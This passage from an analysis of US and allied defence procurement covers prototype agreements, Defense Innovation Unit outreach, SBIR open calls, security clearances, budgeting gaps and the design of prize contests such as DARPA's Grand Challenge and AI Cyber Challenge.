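A prototype agreement can lead to a much larger order without a second competition, which is its greatest attraction for a startup. The DoD first invites proposals and chooses one or more companies through a competition, and those companies build and demonstrate their prototypes. If the DoD determines that a company has successfully completed its project, it may give that company a follow-on production award, either as another agreement outside the FAR or as a FAR contract. If the award will exceed $100 million, one of a small group of senior officials must find in writing that it is essential to critical national security objectives and notify Congress at the time.

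The competition for the prototype may therefore be the only one that takes place. A firm that ignored a $5 million trial of drone software may also have missed the chance to bid for production worth a hundred times as much. It may have had no warning, because U.S. Code section 4022 allows the follow-on award even if the original invitation never mentioned one. A buyer who wants good offers should advertise the prototype widely and announce any plan for production.

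The DoD also has the most bargaining power before it chooses a winner. If it pays two companies to build prototypes, it can compare their prices and results at the end, but if it pays only one, that company knows the DoD's alternative is to start again. The DoD's guide recommends that officials define success and set the price of any follow-on production before they select a prototype. The Congressional Research Service notes that this is a best practice, not a requirement. Officials need to define success especially carefully for AI, because a system that performs well in a demonstration on familiar footage may still fail against an enemy who has changed camouflage.

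For the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System, for example, Microsoft modified its commercial augmented-reality headset to help soldiers perceive their surroundings and acquire targets. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion, but cut the programme back after hardware and software problems caused delays. By April 2025, the Army had committed about $1.4 billion and was planning a new competition for a different version.

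Most large weapons do not follow this route. GAO examined 18 weapon programmes that began with prototype agreements, in air and missile defence, long-range artillery and space. Only two planned to use the follow-on authority. Ten had moved or planned to move to FAR contracts without using that authority, two would field their satellites through successive prototype agreements, and four had not settled on a route. Officials wanted the standard contract's protections for expensive production, and many of the prototypes needed more development before anyone could build them in quantity. The sample was not representative, but the officials' reasoning suggests that programmes will use the follow-on authority more often for AI software than for missiles, because software needs no new factory. One of the two programmes that planned a follow-on award was a software-intensive command system for missile-warning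 satellites.

A prime that brought in a startup to qualify for a prototype agreement faces a looser rule at the production stage, where the four conditions no longer apply. Five of the 18 programmes had kept or planned to keep their non-traditional firms in production, and seven had not decided. In one programme, the prime bought the smaller company. Other transaction agreements are no longer the only way to get a production order without a new competition. The 2026 act lets the DoD give follow-on production contracts to winners of "commercial solutions openings", competitions for innovative products in which firms can start with a short proposal, according to GovWin's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*.

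### Who gets the money

DoD spending commitments under other transaction agreements for prototypes and production rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. Commitments from 2021 to 2024 totalled $62.9 billion, 90 percent of it for prototypes. In March 2025 the defence secretary made these agreements the default for programmes on the DoD's software acquisition pathway, but GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) found no real increase in their use by December.

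Supporters defend these agreements as a way to reach new suppliers. GAO found that about 94 percent of the money went to agreements in which at least one non-traditional firm took part to a significant extent, but this figure includes the full value of each agreement, not just the non-traditional firms' share. If Lockheed Martin led a $500 million project and a small company received $10 million to supply specialised optics, all $500 million would fall within the 94 percent. The DoD does not know how much of the $59 billion in such agreements reached non-traditional firms.

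Among the ten largest recipients, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon directly received a combined $8.2 billion, or 13 percent of the total. The only two non-traditional firms on the list, neither of them a startup, were Microsoft and the drug company AstraZeneca, which was there because of the pandemic. The other four recipients manage consortia and handled $24.5 billion.

A consortium is a group of companies, universities and non-profit organisations interested in one field of technology. For a fee, a management organisation, usually non-profit, recruits the members, sends them the government's requests for proposals and distributes the money. Half of all prototype spending from 2021 to 2024 went through consortia. Consortia give officials a ready list of possible suppliers, but a startup that has not joined may never see the request. In the four consortia that GAO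 examined, non-traditional firms made up 80 to 85 percent of the members and led about 50 to 60 percent of the projects, but these figures do not show who got most of the money.

Part of the problem is the federal contract database. Under some consortium agreements, officials record each new project as a change to the original agreement, and the database automatically copies the old entry, including the consortium manager's name. Of 2,431 relevant records from fiscal 2023 and 2024, 395 named the manager as the company doing the work. The DoD knew even less about what its prototypes led to. It reported 48 FAR production contracts that had grown out of prototype agreements in fiscal 2023, but auditors found that only seven fit that description. Congress has since ordered the DoD to set up a process by December 2025 for tracking the number and value of awards to non-traditional firms.

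The Congressional Research Service reports that critics suspect officials give these agreements to large established contractors partly to escape the oversight of a normal contract. The data are too poor to settle whether this is true, but they show that these contractors use the agreements heavily and that many non-traditional firms take part, often as subcontractors. Established contractors led most of the 18 weapon programmes, and the Army had chosen a non-traditional firm to lead only two.

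### The same targeting tool under two agreements

Suppose the Army wants software that finds armoured vehicles in drone video and sends their coordinates to an artillery crew. A startup that has never worked for the government offers a prototype for $40 million, and the Army expects to spend another $300 million on the finished tool.

The Army might choose an other transaction agreement because it can draft the work plan with the company and change it as the software develops. The agreement may also save time. One official told GAO that proposals typically arrive one to two months after the invitation, compared with three to six months for a FAR contract. But the agreements in GAO's sample took from about one month to 16 months to award, and the DoD's guide calls it a myth that they are always faster, since the parties can negotiate every term.

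At $40 million, the prototype needs none of the special approvals in section 4022. Procurement ethics rules apply under either form, but the other safeguards differ.

| Safeguard | Under a FAR contract | Under an other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GAO access to the company's records | Standard clause | Not compulsory for this startup; the Army must ask |
| Information about costs | Startup largely exempt since the 2026 act | The Army must ask |
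| Ending the agreement | The government can end it alone | Negotiable; some agreements let the company withdraw |
| Rights in the code, training data and model | Default rules, which favour whoever paid | The Army must negotiate each one |
| Work during a dispute | The company normally has to continue | The Army must negotiate this |
| Error limits, independent tests and control of updates | The Army must write them | The Army must write them |

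The law generally requires any prototype agreement above $5 million to include a clause giving the GAO, Congress's auditor, access to the company's records (first row), but it exempts a company that has signed no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year. The least familiar supplier can therefore receive, for example, $40 million for a targeting tool without opening its records to the GAO. If a prime contractor signed the same agreement, the clause would be compulsory unless the head of the contracting office waived it and told Congress why.

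The startup's right to withdraw may be tolerable while the software is on a test range. Once artillery crews rely on the software, the Army needs a long notice period and enough access to the code and model for someone else to keep it running, or it will face lock-in. The Army also has to settle who owns the labelled footage and the version of the model that the startup trained on it. A FAR contract would at least provide default terms for these rights, though they would not always be good for the Army, because a startup that paid for its own model would keep most of the rights in it.

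Neither legal form includes safeguards specific to AI. No standard clause limits how often the software may mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle, or lets the Army refuse a retrained model until its own testers have passed it. The Army must write those terms under either form, along with any limits the company wants on how the tool is used. An other transaction agreement may make this easier, because officials can work out realistic error limits with the engineers before signing.

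The case for an other transaction agreement is weaker when the supplier is a prime. A prime already has accounting systems that satisfy the government, so the Army would give up useful cost information and get little in return. DoD contracting officials likewise told GAO that these agreements make more sense for non-traditional firms than for traditional ones. One official who had signed a production agreement thought the government would have got a better price under a FAR contract.

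The Army can copy any FAR protection it wants into the startup's agreement, but it needs officials who know which ones matter. One part of the DoD has turned down requests for production agreements because it had too few people with the experience. Officials should also ask for these protections while two startups are still competing for the $40 million, when either may accept an audit clause or a ban on sudden withdrawal to win. After one of them has the only successful prototype, the Army will be negotiating the $300 million order with a company that has no competitor.

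## Reaching new suppliers through outreach programmes

An army can only make startups compete for a contract if more than one of them bids, and many AI companies never read military tenders. Armed forces therefore run outreach programmes that look for such companies, pay them for a small trial and introduce them to units that might buy their products. These programmes find new suppliers fairly reliably but turn trials into orders less reliably, mainly because the office that runs a trial seldom controls the money for buying the product.

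### From a published problem to a place in the budget

The best-documented programme is the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which the DoD set up in Silicon Valley in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the armed forces. A DIU project starts with a short public description of a military problem. In September 2026, for example, the DIU notice *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* requested AI software to combine scattered sensor data into one current picture of space and missile threats. The notice let companies choose the method but set a few firm limits, such as a maximum of five seconds between receiving new data and displaying it. It also required confidence scores on the software's outputs, and documents that would let the government evaluate the models and their training data. A short problem statement can therefore include AI safeguards that standard contract clauses lack.

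Companies respond to the problems DIU posts through a commercial solutions opening, a light form of competition that DIU devised in 2016. *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (Beck, 2025), testimony to Congress by the unit's director at the time, reports that DIU posted 27 problems in fiscal 2024, received 2,436 proposals and awarded 81 prototype contracts. The contracts were worth $403.8 million in total, an average of about $5 million each. *Defense Innovation Unit Transitioned 10 Commercial Prototypes to DOD Users* (Edwards, 2024) reports that DIU took an average of 197 days to award a prototype contract in fiscal 2023. That is slightly longer than the six months that some startups told Bowne they could wait.

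DIU also has to find a military user, because it has no troops of its own. It places staff in the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations around the world, to learn what the commands need. Since the 2023 reforms, each project must also have a partner, usually one of the armed services, with a credible way to adopt the product on a large scale.

The partner normally has to pay for production from its own budget. In fiscal 2024, Congress gave DIU some flexible money to cover production until the partner can pay. DIU spent $15 million of it on small drones for Army companies, units of up to 200 soldiers, and the first drones arrived within six months. The Army still had to find money for more drones in later years. Another DoD fund, APFIT, pays for early production by small and non-traditional firms, and has invested more than $925 million, according to the Office of the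 Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering.

Teleidoscope, a small AI supplier, got through every stage. The air defences around Washington relied on ageing cameras to watch for aircraft, and the company took 18 months to provide a replacement that uses AI to recognise and identify the aircraft. The Defense Innovation Unit's *FY 2023 Annual Report* credits a $16.77 million APFIT award with bringing the system, which already worked, into service several years early.

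### What the Defense Innovation Unit's figures count

By May 2025, DIU had made 531 prototype awards worth $2.4 billion to 411 companies, according to Beck. More than 91 percent of the awards went to non-traditional contractors, but that category is very broad, so the 32 percent that went to first-time DoD suppliers is a better measure of outreach. A year later, Beck's successor, Owen West, promised Congress that the unit would "measure everything", but *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (West, 2026) gave no newer totals.

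DIU calls it a "transition" when a completed prototype leads to a production or service contract with a US government body. Its cumulative transition rate rose from 47 percent at the end of fiscal 2022 to 51 percent in 2023 and 56 percent in 2024. GAO describes the 2023 figure as a share of completed prototypes. Of all 450 awards DIU had made by then, 62 had transitioned, or about 14 percent. That figure understates the success rate because it counts trials that were still running as failures, but a startup that has just won a DIU award cannot assume it has an even chance of a production contract.

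The word "transition" also covers contracts of very different value. DIU counts a listing on a federal price schedule as a transition, which allows agencies to buy a product but does not require them to. The $5.5 billion in production contracts that DIU reported by September 2023 was the sum of the contracts' ceilings, the most the government could spend under them. Neither the number of transitions nor their total ceiling measures how many soldiers use the products.

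A programme designed to attract new suppliers can be just as useful to an established contractor with a suitable product. Defense News' *Pentagon technology hub sees lower transition rate, higher value deals* (2024) reported that a small underwater drone had led to a contract worth up to $350 million, the largest that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) had made possible since its foundation. The drone's manufacturer was Huntington Ingalls Industries, which builds aircraft carriers and submarines for the US Navy.

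The number of transitions fell from 17 in fiscal 2022 to 10 in 2023 and rose to 13 in 2024. DIU said the number depends partly on whether a military partner is ready and has the funds, which a company cannot control. A low transition rate is not necessarily bad, because some trials should show that a product doesn't work. DIU's figures would be more informative if they separated prototypes that failed their tests from those that passed but found no buyer.

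### Clearing startups for secret work

A startup may build the wrong product because it is not allowed to know what the military needs. To discuss classified requirements, a company's staff need personal clearances, and the company itself needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that it can be trusted with secrets. Chang explains in *DARPA’s BRIDGES Program Offers Pathfinder for Acquisition Innovation* that a company needs a clearance to win a classified contract, but needs a classified contract to get the clearance. Established contractors rarely face this problem because they already employ many cleared people.

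The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, ran a 30-month pilot that ended in 2025. It chose 19 small and non-traditional companies, sponsored their clearances before it had classified work for them, and introduced them to military offices with classified problems to solve. DARPA tells applicants that once a company has its facility clearance, it can put more staff forward for personal clearances and rent or build secure rooms. The 19 sponsorships were due to run until September 2026.

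That same month DIU announced a similar plan. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) reports that DIU will invite companies in one field of technology to share information such as a product roadmap. Those it selects will receive a low-cost prototype contract, and DIU will sponsor their facility clearances for more than a year. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency will still decide whether each company qualifies. The agency's chief operating officer, Blake Moore, said that a new process had already made clearances for such companies five to six times faster, but did not give the waiting time in days.

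Part of the gain comes from checking a company's staff, premises and equipment at the same time, which need not weaken any of the checks. The agency also uses AI to prioritise, review and triage cases. The risk of this depends on how often the software passes a company that a human investigator would have stopped. Clearance checks are partly meant to find foreign owners and investors, and a venture-funded startup may have many investors.

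The clearance plan is part of DIU's Bridge Program, which started in August 2026. In the founding memo, quoted by MeriTalk, West wrote that "delivering prototypes quickly is no longer good enough". According to DefenseScoop's *DIU tries to transition tech to the frontlines faster*, West wants to open shared classified offices across the country, give young companies better access to military testing, and halve the time it takes to approve software for military networks, all within a year. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies* that the DoD also plans to produce about 50 mobile secure rooms for companies. For now, only companies that already work with DIU can use the programme's services, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Bridge Program*.

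All of this should help startups that have a willing military customer but are stuck on compliance. It will do little for a company whose customer has no money to spend.

### Open calls against narrow ones

DIU's record cannot show how much difference an award makes, because the companies it picks might have won military contracts anyway. Much better evidence comes from the US Air Force, which for a time ran two kinds of small-business competition side by side. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared what happened to the winners and losers of each.

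Both competitions were part of the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which Congress created in 1982 and now supports research at small firms through 11 federal agencies. A company first wins a small Phase 1 award to show that its idea is feasible. It can then apply for a Phase 2 award, worth between $300,000 and $2 million at the Air Force, to build a prototype. If the military wants to use the result, it has to sign a separate contract outside the programme.

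Traditionally the Air Force told applicants exactly what to invent, such as a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". Officials worried that such specific calls attracted the same firms again and again, some of which lived on research awards and rarely produced anything the military used. They also worried about the large contractors. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, the researchers' summary of their own study, compares the large contractors' patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them, with those of similar firms outside defence. The large contractors were about 15 percent ahead in 1976 and between 15 and 40 percent behind in 2019. Patents are an imperfect measure because defence companies keep some of their inventions secret.

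In May 2018 the Air Force added an "Open" competition, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. A Phase 1 winner received about $50,000 and had three months to investigate the idea and look for an interested Air Force customer. Winners of the older "Conventional" competitions received $150,000 for nine months.

#### How the comparison works

In both competitions, evaluators scored applications on technology, team and commercial potential, and the Air Force funded the highest-scoring ones until the money ran out. A company that barely won is likely to resemble one that barely lost, so the award is the probable cause of any later difference between them. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Howell and colleagues checked that scores did not bunch just above the cutoff, as they might if evaluators had raised their favourites'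 scores, and that firms on either side had similar histories.

In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

Y = α + β₁ × Award + β₂ × (Award × Open) + controls

Y is 1 if the company later achieved a given result, such as a DoD contract, and 0 otherwise. "Award" is 1 for winners, and "Open" is 1 for the Open competition. The effect of winning a Conventional award is β₁, and the effect of winning an Open award is β₁ + β₂. The controls include each company's score, its rank above or below the cutoff, and a separate baseline for each competition.

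The main sample contained 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won an SBIR award before. Of these, 1,227 applied in Conventional competitions and 1,056 in Open ones. The researchers followed them until January 2023, at least 37 months after the last award. The table gives the estimated effect of winning, in percentage points.

| Later result | Share of all firms in the sample (%) | Effect of a Conventional award | Effect of an Open award |
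|---|---|---|---|
| DoD contract outside SBIR, above $50,000 | 16.6 | −8.6 (not significant) | +11.4 |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2 | −0.6 (not significant) | +11.8 |
| Patent | 11.2 | −8.7 (weakly significant) | +8.9 |
| Two or more SBIR awards | 3.1 | +9.3 (weakly significant) | −0.7 (no effect) |

An Open award made a later DoD contract considerably more likely and more than doubled the typical chance of raising venture capital, although Open winners received only a third as much money as Conventional winners. A Conventional award seems to have increased only the chance of winning another SBIR award.

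Howell and colleagues think Open awards work because companies often know about useful technologies that the Air Force has not thought to ask for. A winner can also show investors that a very large customer is interested. Their most striking example is Anduril, which won an Open award in 2019, which they describe as its first contract with the US government, and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023. But Anduril already had venture funding, and nobody can tell from one company how much a $50,000 award contributed.

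#### Did the Open call simply attract better companies?

Open applicants were more likely than Conventional applicants to be based in San Francisco, Boston or New York (about 20 percent compared with 12 percent) and to have venture capital already (9.7 percent compared with 2.3 percent). They were less likely to have held a DoD contract. If these differences explained the results, the Air Force could have achieved the same results by advertising its old competitions in Silicon Valley, without changing the rules.

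Howell and colleagues' results barely changed when they took account of each company's age, size and technology. Among 507 companies that had applied to a Conventional competition before an Open one, winning an Open award raised the chance of a later DoD contract by 15.1 percentage points, although the effect on venture capital was no longer clear. They also used software to measure how varied the proposals were in each Conventional competition. Winners of competitions with more varied proposals later patented more than winners of narrower ones, but the evidence on later DoD contracts was weaker. Under their most pessimistic assumptions, hidden differences between applicants could account for about half of Open's advantage in DoD contracts and venture capital.

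The gap in military contracts between Open and Conventional awards was clear among companies more than about four years old but not among younger ones. The pattern was reversed for venture capital. An open call may therefore help a new company mainly to raise funding, and a somewhat older one to find a military customer.

#### How far the result reaches

The main weakness is the measure of success. Howell and colleagues treat a later DoD contract as a sign that the military has adopted the technology, but they could link contracts only to companies, and a company might have sold the DoD something else. In one of their own examples, the rocket firm Aevum won an Open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September, before a three-month study would normally have finished. Comparing winners with near-losers should remove such coincidences on average, so the award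 probably did help firms to win contracts, but this does not show that troops used what the firms had proposed.

The estimates are also imprecise. The 20-point gap between Open and Conventional awards in later DoD contracts could plausibly be as small as about 1 point or as large as 39. When the researchers included all 21,365 proposals since 2003, the gap fell to 9.4 points and the estimated effect of an Open award fell to about 7 points. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size. The main sample includes hundreds of Open applicants but only six Open competitions, all from the programme's first two years, when its novelty may have attracted unusual attention from Air Force customers. Two of the researchers also had ties to the military. Rathje works for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid special government employee of the DoD during the research.

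Finally, the study covers unclassified projects in every field, not just AI. It compares small companies only with one another, so it cannot show that a startup would do a job better than a prime contractor.

#### Newcomers or old hands?

The National Academies' more recent *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) is more favourable to repeat winners. It concludes that companies usually need a lot of experience with the DoD before it adopts their inventions. Companies with at least five Phase 1 awards were much more likely to win further DoD or private funding. *Overview of the SBIR Program* (Feldman, 2025), a set of slides by one of the review's chairs, reports that only firms with more than 50 awards went on to sell to the DoD through procurement contracts, which are used to buy finished equipment.

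The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Howell and colleagues measured how a first award affects a company, and counted any later DoD contract, including one for more research. The National Academies compared firms with many awards and firms with few. Such a comparison cannot easily show whether experience makes a company better at dealing with the DoD or good companies win more often. The 50-award figure is still a reason to doubt that a small research award will lead quickly to an order. But it omits some successes, because small firms often sell their technology to a prime contractor that builds it into a larger system.

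The National Academies agree that open calls bring in new suppliers, but doubt that every part of the DoD should run them the same way, because a small agency can struggle to process so many unrelated proposals. Since 2022, Congress has required each DoD component with an SBIR programme to run an open call. In April 2026, it reauthorised the whole SBIR programme until September 2031, according to *Nurturing America's Seed Fund* in Issues in Science and Technology.

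For AI, an open call makes most sense when the military does not know what the technology could do for it. An army that already knows it wants software to spot vehicles in drone video would do better to publish that problem, as DIU does, and let companies choose the method.

### Outreach in Ukraine, Britain and NATO

Ukraine's government started Brave1 in April 2023 to connect its many small weapons developers with the front. A Ukrainian team can register a product, have military experts assess it, and apply for a grant and a trial. Early grants were mostly in the tens of thousands of dollars. Brave1 differs most from DIU in how products reach buyers. Since 2025, combat units have been able to order drones and other equipment from its online market with points they earn for confirmed strikes on Russian targets, so a company can win customers without waiting for a central programme to adopt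 its product. Developers had registered several thousand products by 2025, and the defence ministry had given a few hundred of them the code that marks equipment as approved for supply. That is far more than DIU's 62 transitions over eight years, but the comparison is rough, since Ukraine is fighting for survival and a code allows purchases but does not guarantee them.

The United Kingdom reorganised its programmes in July 2025 by creating UK Defence Innovation, with a protected budget of £400 million a year. It took over the work of several older bodies, including the Defence and Security Accelerator, which had invited ideas from universities and companies of any size and usually paid the full cost of the projects it chose. The accelerator ran both themed competitions and an open call much like the Air Force's. It is too early for a fair count of the products UK Defence Innovation has brought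 into service. Its budget is meant to bring promising products closer to an order than the accelerator could, and it should be judged on whether it does so.

NATO's accelerator, DIANA, admits companies from the alliance's member states whose technology has both civilian and military uses. It chose 44 of about 1,300 applicants for its first group in 2023. Each received €100,000 and access to mentors and test centres for a programme of roughly six months, and could compete for up to €300,000 more. The 2026 group has 150 companies. DIANA is further from the final buyer than the other programmes because NATO leaves most weapons purchases to its members. A company that does well must still persuade at least one national defence ministry to place an order, and each ministry has its own rules and budget. The number of companies DIANA admits is therefore a poor measure of how much of their technology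 reaches soldiers.

These programmes mostly serve companies from their own country or alliance. DIU is somewhat more open. By September 2023 it had made 27 awards, worth $75.9 million, to companies from ten foreign countries.

### New suppliers in China

American officials often justify outreach by pointing to China, whose government has long promoted "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian technology and companies for military purposes. For a 2025 analysis of how far this has gone in AI, CSET researchers collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military had awarded in 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two.

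Large state-owned defence groups and the universities close to them were still among the leading winners. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were what CSET calls non-traditional vendors, mostly smaller firms that report no state ownership, and about two-thirds of these had been founded since 2010. China's military buys AI from many young companies, though outsiders often think its defence industry is closed to all but state enterprises.

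CSET's category differs from the American legal one, so its three-quarters figure is not comparable with DIU's 91 percent. A count of organisations is also a poor guide to how the money is divided, since one state-owned group may win contracts worth more than those of dozens of small firms. Public notices leave out secret purchases, which probably include some of the most sensitive weapons. The data show that new firms can get into the Chinese market, but not whether the military uses what it buys from them or whether the products work.

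### When the pilot succeeds and no order follows

People in American defence call the gap between a successful prototype and a production order the "valley of death". The Defense Innovation Board's *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation* (2025), a report by a panel of outside advisers to the DoD, argues that the department has made progress in buying technology but has never turned its methods into a repeatable process for getting new products across this gap.

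The budget calendar explains much of the problem. Suppose the trial of the vehicle-spotting software ends successfully in March 2027. The next US fiscal year begins that October, but the Army will have drafted its spending plans for that year in 2026, before anyone knew whether the software worked. Unless an official risked reserving money in advance, the first regular opportunity is the budget that starts in October 2028, about 18 months after the trial. A prime can keep its engineers busy on other contracts until then, but a startup that can survive only six months without income can't wait that long, and even if the company survives, its best people may leave.

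Suppliers face obstacles besides money. West told Congress that commercial products too often get stuck waiting for permission to run on military networks, or for access to classified systems and test ranges. A successful demonstration can hide these problems, because the company may run the software on its own laptops, with unclassified footage and its own engineers in the room. Soldiers could not use that version in the field, and the remaining work may cost more than the trial did.

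A buyer can find most of these problems before the trial begins by asking who will place the order. The buyer needs the name of the office that would own the product, pay for its upkeep and train people to use it. Support from an enthusiastic innovation office or a general who liked the demonstration is not enough. The office that would own the product should also help to write the test, because if it has agreed in advance on an acceptable error rate, it will find it harder to say afterwards that it needed something else.

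A budget line is the next thing to look for, and Congress now appears to require one for some of the larger small-business awards. According to the grant-advice site Granted AI, a company seeking such an award from the DoD needs a senior procurement official's commitment to include the product in the department's multi-year spending plan, and at least 20 percent in matching money from DoD sources outside the programme. Money from a military office's own budget is better evidence of demand than a letter of support. But the rule favours products that an existing office already wants, so it could shut out the unexpected ideas that open calls are good at finding. It makes more sense for a large prototype award than for a first $50,000 study.

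The buyer should also check early whether the trial version can run where soldiers will use it. For the vehicle-spotting software, that means starting the network approval and any clearances while the engineers are still training the model, and testing on the Army's own computers well before the final demonstration. If the project still has no owner, budget line or application for network approval halfway through the trial, a good final result will probably not lead to an order. The programme can then look for another military user while the company still has money, or tell the company plainly that no order is likely so it can move its engineers to work for other customers.

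## Running a prize competition

In a prize competition, the organiser announces a task, tests every entry in the same way and pays for results. It can also publicly promise in advance to buy a set number of units from the winners, whereas a successful pilot often leads to no order because nobody planned for one. New suppliers tend to like contests because a working product counts for more than a polished proposal, but they usually have to build that product with their own money.

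### Choosing the rules

Entrants will build whatever scores well, so the organiser's hardest choice is what to measure. Suppose the Army holds a contest for software that spots armoured vehicles in drone video, and scores each program only on how many it finds. The best strategy is to flag anything that might be armoured, including buses. The Army can deduct points for false alarms, but if speed also earns points, a fast program might still win despite making many of them. Alternatively, the Army can disqualify any program that exceeds a fixed error rate. This stops entrants from trading accuracy for speed past that limit, but gives them no reason to do better than the limit. For serious errors, a contest probably needs both a limit and a deduction.

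Open entry gives the organiser the best chance of finding a firm it has never heard of. But every extra entrant takes up time on the test range, so organisers often hold a cheap qualifying round first. They may also exclude products for reasons unrelated to performance, such as the motors' country of origin. These exclusions can be sensible, but they usually reduce the number of entries or raise prices.

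The prize must be large enough to justify the cost of competing. The organiser can pay all of it to the final winner or spread it over several stages, and can add a production order. These decisions largely determine how much firms will invest and which firms can afford to take part.

### How much firms will spend to win

Economists often use a simple model named after Gordon Tullock, in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of what all the entrants spend. A firm that spends x, while its rivals together spend y, wins the prize V with probability x/(x + y). Its expected gain is therefore Vx/(x + y) − x. The firm keeps raising x until another dollar of spending adds only a dollar of expected prize money, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. If there are n equal firms, y is (n − 1)x, and each firm spends:

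x = V(n − 1)/n²

For a prize of $10 million, the formula gives these results, in millions of dollars:

| Equal entrants | Spending by each | Spending by all | Chance of winning | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 10% | 0.1 |

Extra entrants raise total spending but reduce what each firm invests. An army that knows roughly what it needs may do better with two firms spending $2.5 million each than with ten spending $0.9 million each. If nobody knows which approach will work, more entrants give it more chances of getting an unusually good idea. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied more than 9,000 software contests and found that additional rivals discouraged effort but improved the overall result when the problem was highly uncertain.

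The expected gain of $0.1 million is also only an average. Nine of the ten entrants lose $0.9 million each and one gains $9.1 million. Lockheed Martin could enter many such contests and cover its losses with its wins. A startup with $1 million in the bank might not survive its first loss, so it may not enter even if its engineers are as good as anyone's.

Stage payments reduce this risk. Suppose the organiser pays each of the ten firms $0.3 million for a working prototype and leaves $7 million for the winner, keeping the total at $10 million. If all ten earn the payment, each firm in the model spends $0.63 million and a loser loses only $0.33 million. But the organiser gets less effort, because the firms' total spending falls from $9 million to $6.3 million. The organiser should make the payment depend on a real test, or firms will enter just to collect it.

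A promised order, by contrast, increases spending. If the winner expects another $10 million in profit from production, the prize is in effect worth $20 million, and each of the ten firms will spend $1.8 million. They will spend this much only if they believe the promise, and they still need enough cash to last until the order arrives. The model also leaves out differences in ability. When one firm is clearly ahead, its rivals may decide that serious spending is pointless.

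### Cash prizes and production orders

Che, Iossa and Rey compared prizes with production contracts as rewards in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (2021). In their model, a buyer needs an idea and a firm that can carry it out cheaply. The buyer cannot verify how hard firms work on the idea, and only each firm knows its own production costs. Giving the inventor the production contract encourages research, but another firm might make the product for less.

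When an idea's value is above a certain threshold, the buyer should favour the inventor in awarding the contract, even over a somewhat cheaper rival. Below the threshold, the buyer should put the inventor at a disadvantage, so that firms have less reason to settle for small improvements. A cash prize is worth adding only when the idea is valuable enough.

This supports promising orders to the winners of military contests, provided that the army can still buy elsewhere if the winning idea turns out to have only modest value. It also assumes that the army can measure that value, which is difficult after a few days on a test range. The army can switch to another supplier only if that supplier can make the winner's product. A second factory could build a simple drone if the army had the right to share the drawings. For a trained AI model, the contest rules would have to give the army rights to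 the model and its training data.

### What DARPA's contests produced

In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle completed a desert route of about 142 miles in the shortest time. Of 106 applicants, 15 reached the final that March. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after about 7.4 miles, and DARPA did not award the prize.

DARPA doubled the prize and ran the contest again in October 2005, over 132 miles. 195 teams applied and 23 reached the final. All but one of the finalists went further than the best vehicle had in 2004, and five completed the route. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. Oshkosh Truck, an established maker of military vehicles, also finished, but took longer than the ten-hour limit.

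Much of this improvement probably came from repeating the task, because teams could fix vehicles that had already failed. The contest was also cheap for DARPA, which paid one $2 million prize while universities, companies and sponsors paid most of the development costs.

DARPA scored the vehicles on speed over a route without pedestrians or ordinary traffic. It dealt with safety mainly by requiring every entrant to fit a radio-controlled emergency stop. The results were therefore weak evidence of how the vehicles would drive near people. DARPA added moving traffic in another contest in 2007.

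The contests created expertise very effectively, but the military had no plan to employ it. The winners received no military order, and many of the best people went into the civilian car industry. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009. Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon later ran that project, which became Waymo, and then co-founded the self-driving truck company Aurora. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, but the DoD fell far short.

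DARPA used stage payments much more heavily in the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. DARPA first gave seven small companies $1 million each to help them compete. About 40 teams took part in the semi-final in August 2024, and the best seven received $2 million each. The top three in the final a year later won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA had paid $21 million of the $29.5 million total before the final. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave teams access to their models, so a small team could compete without training its own frontier model.

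Team Atlanta won the final. Its members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung's research arm and two South Korean universities. Two security firms, Trail of Bits and Theori, came second and third. Together, the seven finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

The scoring rules rewarded a working repair more than the discovery of a flaw. They also set a good example by penalising mistakes. Systems that submitted many wrong answers scored lower, and a repair had to leave the program working. The organisers did not score the risk of misuse, although a system that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. The finalists agreed to publish their code, and DARPA and its partner agency set aside another $1.4 million to help bring the technology to software that hospitals, utilities and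 other essential services rely on. Others could therefore use the results even if no government office placed an order.

### Drone Dominance: from call to delivery

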